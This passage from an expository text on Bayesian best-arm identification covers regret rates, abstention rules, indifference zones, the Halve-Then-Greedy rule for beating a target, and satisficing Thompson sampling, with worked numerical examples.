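Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification*, proved that 1/T is the best possible rate for final regret with yes/no results and a broad class of continuous priors. Their own rule tries all the options equally at first, drops those that are clearly behind, and divides the remaining trials equally among the rest. If the first stage is a small part of a very long experiment, and the K success rates have independent flat priors, final regret is at most about

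(K − 1)/(K + 1) × 1/T.

The predicted regret is 1/(3T) for two options and 0.82/T for ten. The number of options matters so little because the experiment soon discards the poor ones, and three or more options are rarely almost tied for first place. In simulations with 2 to 10 options and 100,000 trials per option, the rule's regret came very close to the prediction. Komiyama and colleagues proved that no rule can improve on it by more than a factor of 4.8, and they suspect that no rule can improve on it at all.

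### Allowing "no winner"

*Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, by Huang, Hou and Tan, lets the experimenter end without naming a winner in a small share α of problems drawn from the prior. The aim is to make undetected errors rare, in which the experimenter names an option that isn't the best.

Their rule gives every option at least about √t of the first t trials. When no option is short of that minimum, the rule picks the next one at random, with chances proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is how far an option's posterior mean is below the leader's. The leader has the same chance as its closest rival. If two rivals trail by 0.1 and 0.2, the chances are 44% for the leader, 44% for the closer rival and 11% for the other.

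Under the rule, the experimenter calculates at the end how many posterior standard deviations separate the leader from each rival. If the smallest of these numbers is below a cutoff, the experimenter declares no winner. To set the cutoff beforehand, the experimenter simulates the experiment many times with means drawn from the prior, and chooses the value that the smallest number falls below in a share α of the runs.

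With a fixed α, the probability of an undetected error falls exponentially. For small α and very large T, Huang and colleagues proved that it shrinks like

exp(−α²T/(8κ²)),

and that no rule can achieve a better exponent. The formula is easiest to understand with two options. Problems with gaps below α/κ make up a share α of the total, so the rule names a winner only when the estimated gap is larger than this. Even if the options are practically tied, the estimate must be wrong by at least α/κ to produce an undetected error. That is α√T/(2κ) standard errors, and the normal curve gives the exponential.

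With T = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the leading term for the two options with standard normal priors is about 0.0045 when the experimenter must always name a winner. When "no winner" is allowed, it is e^(−9.8), or about 0.00005. Both figures are asymptotic, and the second includes only the exponential part of the answer. Direct calculation also gives about 0.0045 in the first case, but in the second it gives a probability of an undetected error of roughly one in 100 million.

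The cutoff here is 4.4 standard errors, which is far stricter than most people need. Suppose the experimenter instead declares a winner whenever an option's probability of superiority is at least 0.95. In 10,000 problems, about 190 would have no declared winner and two or three would have the wrong one, compared with 45 wrong choices if the experimenter always named a winner. With α = 0.05, 500 problems would have no declared winner, and in about 455 of them the leader would be the better option.

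"No winner" therefore doesn't mean the options are equal. A leader four standard errors ahead is almost certainly better, but it still wouldn't win under this rule. A finding of equivalence in REMAP-CAP is a stronger claim, because it requires a high posterior probability that the difference between treatments is small.

Someone who has to use one of the two options should take the leader, since the final regret is only 0.000056. Declaring no winner makes sense if naming the wrong option would itself do harm, for example by misleading other researchers, and if there is something useful to do instead, such as running another trial.

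The exponential improvement also depends on averaging over the prior. If the options are exactly tied, the rule in the example almost always declares no winner, but near ties are rare under the prior, so they add little to the average chance of "no winner". Huang and colleagues also considered a stricter requirement, that the chance of "no winner" be at most α for every possible pair of means. Under that requirement, the rule can declare no winner only when the estimates are extremely close. With T = 10,000, α = 0.05 and a true gap of 0.04, the chance of naming the wrong option falls only from 2.3% to 2.0%.

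A wrong prior can make experiments end without a winner more often than expected. If the true means have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the assumed 1, near ties are ten times as common as the rule assumes. With the same cutoff, nearly half the experiments would end without a winner.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on a million simulated problems with five options, whose normal priors had means of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. As the number of trials grew, undetected errors fell roughly exponentially when the rule could declare no winner in 1%, 3% or 5% of problems, and much more slowly when it always had to choose. The share of problems without a winner stayed close to the target. At every number of trials tested, the rule made fewer undetected errors than equal allocation with the same share of "no winner" results.

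### Differences too small to matter

The American statistician Robert Bechhofer introduced an older approach, now called the indifference zone, in 1954. The experimenter decides in advance on the smallest difference worth detecting, d, and a probability such as 0.95, then makes the experiment large enough to select the best option with at least that probability whenever it leads the second best by d or more.

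For two options with normal results, the required number of trials of each is 2(1.645σ/d)². With σ = 1 and a margin of d = 0.1, this is about 541. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. If the true gap is smaller than d, the experimenter may well pick the worse option, but the loss is then smaller than d, and the experimenter has already said that a loss that small doesn't matter.

This approach suits someone who has to choose and can name a negligible difference, d. It doesn't need a prior, and it always produces a choice. It can use more samples than necessary, though, because a design with fixed sample sizes must allow for a gap of exactly d even when the real gap is ten times as large.

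### Finding an option that beats a target

Sometimes an experimenter only needs an option that is good enough. A manufacturer may need a design that meets a safety standard, or a charity a programme that does more good than it costs. Li, Jun and colleagues (2026) studied an experimenter who, after a fixed number of trials T, wants to recommend an option whose posterior probability of exceeding a target is at least 1 − δ. If several options exceed the target, any of them will do, so the experimenter needn't run trials to find out which is best.

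Their rule, Halve-Then-Greedy, has four steps:

1. Spend a third of the trials on all the options equally.
2. Drop the half with the lowest averages, divide a small batch of trials among the rest, and repeat until one option remains and has had a batch of its own.
3. Give each remaining trial, at least a third of the total, to the option that currently has the highest probability of exceeding the target. Options dropped earlier can return.
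4. Recommend the option with the highest probability of exceeding the target.

Suppose there are 32 options and 9,600 trials. The first step gives each option 100 trials. The second uses about 2,650 more, in batches of roughly 530, and leaves about 3,750 for the third. If one option is 0.1 above the target, the others are 1 below it, and single results have a standard deviation of 1, the good option will almost certainly survive and end with nearly 4,900 trials. Its average will then be about seven standard errors above the target. Equal allocation would give it 300 trials, and its posterior probability of being above the target would reach 0.99 only about 28% of the time.

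Li and colleagues proved that the chance of ending without the required probability is at most

2KT × exp(−(T − T₀)/(192H)),

where K is the number of options, H measures the difficulty of the problem, and T₀ is a starting cost. H is small when the poor options are far below the best one, because a few trials are enough to reject them. It can also be small when many options are above the target, because each is another chance of success. For problems with exactly one good option, they showed that in the long run no rule can need fewer trials by more than a factor that grows with the logarithm of K.

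The theorem shows which problems are easy, but its constants are too large for planning. In the example with 32 options and δ = 0.01, H is about 131 and T₀ about 137,000, so the limit is no use to an experimenter with 9,600 trials.

In simulations with 32 options, δ = 0.01 and between 576 and 65,536 trials, Li and colleagues compared their rule with equal allocation and with sequential halving, which divides all the trials among successive rounds of elimination. Their rule had a large advantage when one option was 0.1 above the target and the others were 1 below the target, and a smaller advantage when the others were only 0.02 below. With 2,048 trials, their rule gave 51.5% of them to the good option in the first case and 15.4% in the second.

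When 16 of the 32 options were good, sequential halving gave 90.2% of its 2,048 trials to good options, compared with 83.6% for the new rule. But the new rule gave 48.4% of its trials to a single good option, compared with 21.2% for sequential halving. Concentrating the trials helps because the experimenter needs strong evidence about only one option.

In another test, the best option was 1/K above the target and the others were 1 below it. With 64 options, the new rule needed about 100,000 trials to succeed 90% of the time, while sequential halving needed about 350,000 and equal allocation about 3.4 million.

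### A certificate is not proof

A simulated experiment counts as a success when some option reaches a posterior probability of 0.99. This probability is calculated from the prior and the data, so an option below the target can also reach 0.99. Li and colleagues use this to explain why equal allocation did best in the smallest experiments when the poor options were only 0.02 below the target.

Splitting 576 trials equally among the 32 options gives each one 18. Each of the 31 poor options then has about a 0.7% chance of receiving a certificate, so at least one receives a certificate in about 19% of experiments. The good option receives one in only 2.5%. Nearly nine in ten certificates therefore go to an option below the target.

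The problem is the prior, not Bayes' rule. The analysis used a standard normal prior, under which half of all options are above the target and most differ from it by far more than 0.02. If the means came from that prior, at least 99% of the certified options would be above the target. Korteweg's complaint about the best-looking of ten useless drugs applies again, because the prior doesn't describe the options the experimenter has. A prior based on similar options would help, as would a separate trial of the recommended option. An option 0.02 below the target may be harmless if the target is a rough aim, but not if it is a legal limit.

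Even a correct certificate may lead to a poor choice for someone who would benefit from exceeding the target by more. Halve-Then-Greedy can recommend a precisely estimated option over one with a higher posterior mean, as can ranking treatments by their probability of any benefit. The rule is appropriate when the goal is to pass the target, but the posterior mean is a better guide when every further improvement is valuable.

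### Good enough, and soon

Li and colleagues judge Halve-Then-Greedy only by its final recommendation, so poor results in earlier trials don't count against it. When each trial also affects a customer or patient, an experimenter may want to settle on a good option early and keep using it. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting a good enough option "satisficing". Li and colleagues trace their criterion to a 2016 paper by Reverdy and colleagues. That paper also defined an option as satisfactory when it probably exceeded a threshold, but it added up the shortfall over every trial.

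Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, apply the idea to Thompson sampling, which can do badly when finding the best option takes much longer than finding a nearly best one. If there are infinitely many options, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals an option's value exactly, then some untried option is always better than the best one found so far. Thompson sampling therefore keeps trying new options forever and gets 0.5 on average. Someone who accepts the first option worth at least 0.9 needs ten trials on average to find it, and then gets 0.95 on average from every later trial.

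Satisficing Thompson sampling aims for a near-optimal option that takes less information to identify than the best one. Russo and Van Roy proved that its advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large when early results count for more than later ones. With only two or three options and many trials ahead, the experimenter has much less reason to settle for a near-optimal option, since there is usually time to find out which is best.

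The user still has to decide what counts as good enough. In the endless example, a standard of 0.99 would take 100 trials on average to meet, and would raise the average value afterwards only from 0.95 to 0.995. That gain is worth the extra trials for someone with thousands still ahead, but not for someone with 50. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) notes that a target chosen by hand may require more information than necessary for the quality it achieves. It proposes that the learning program compute its own target using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that calculates the least information needed for a given level of accuracy.
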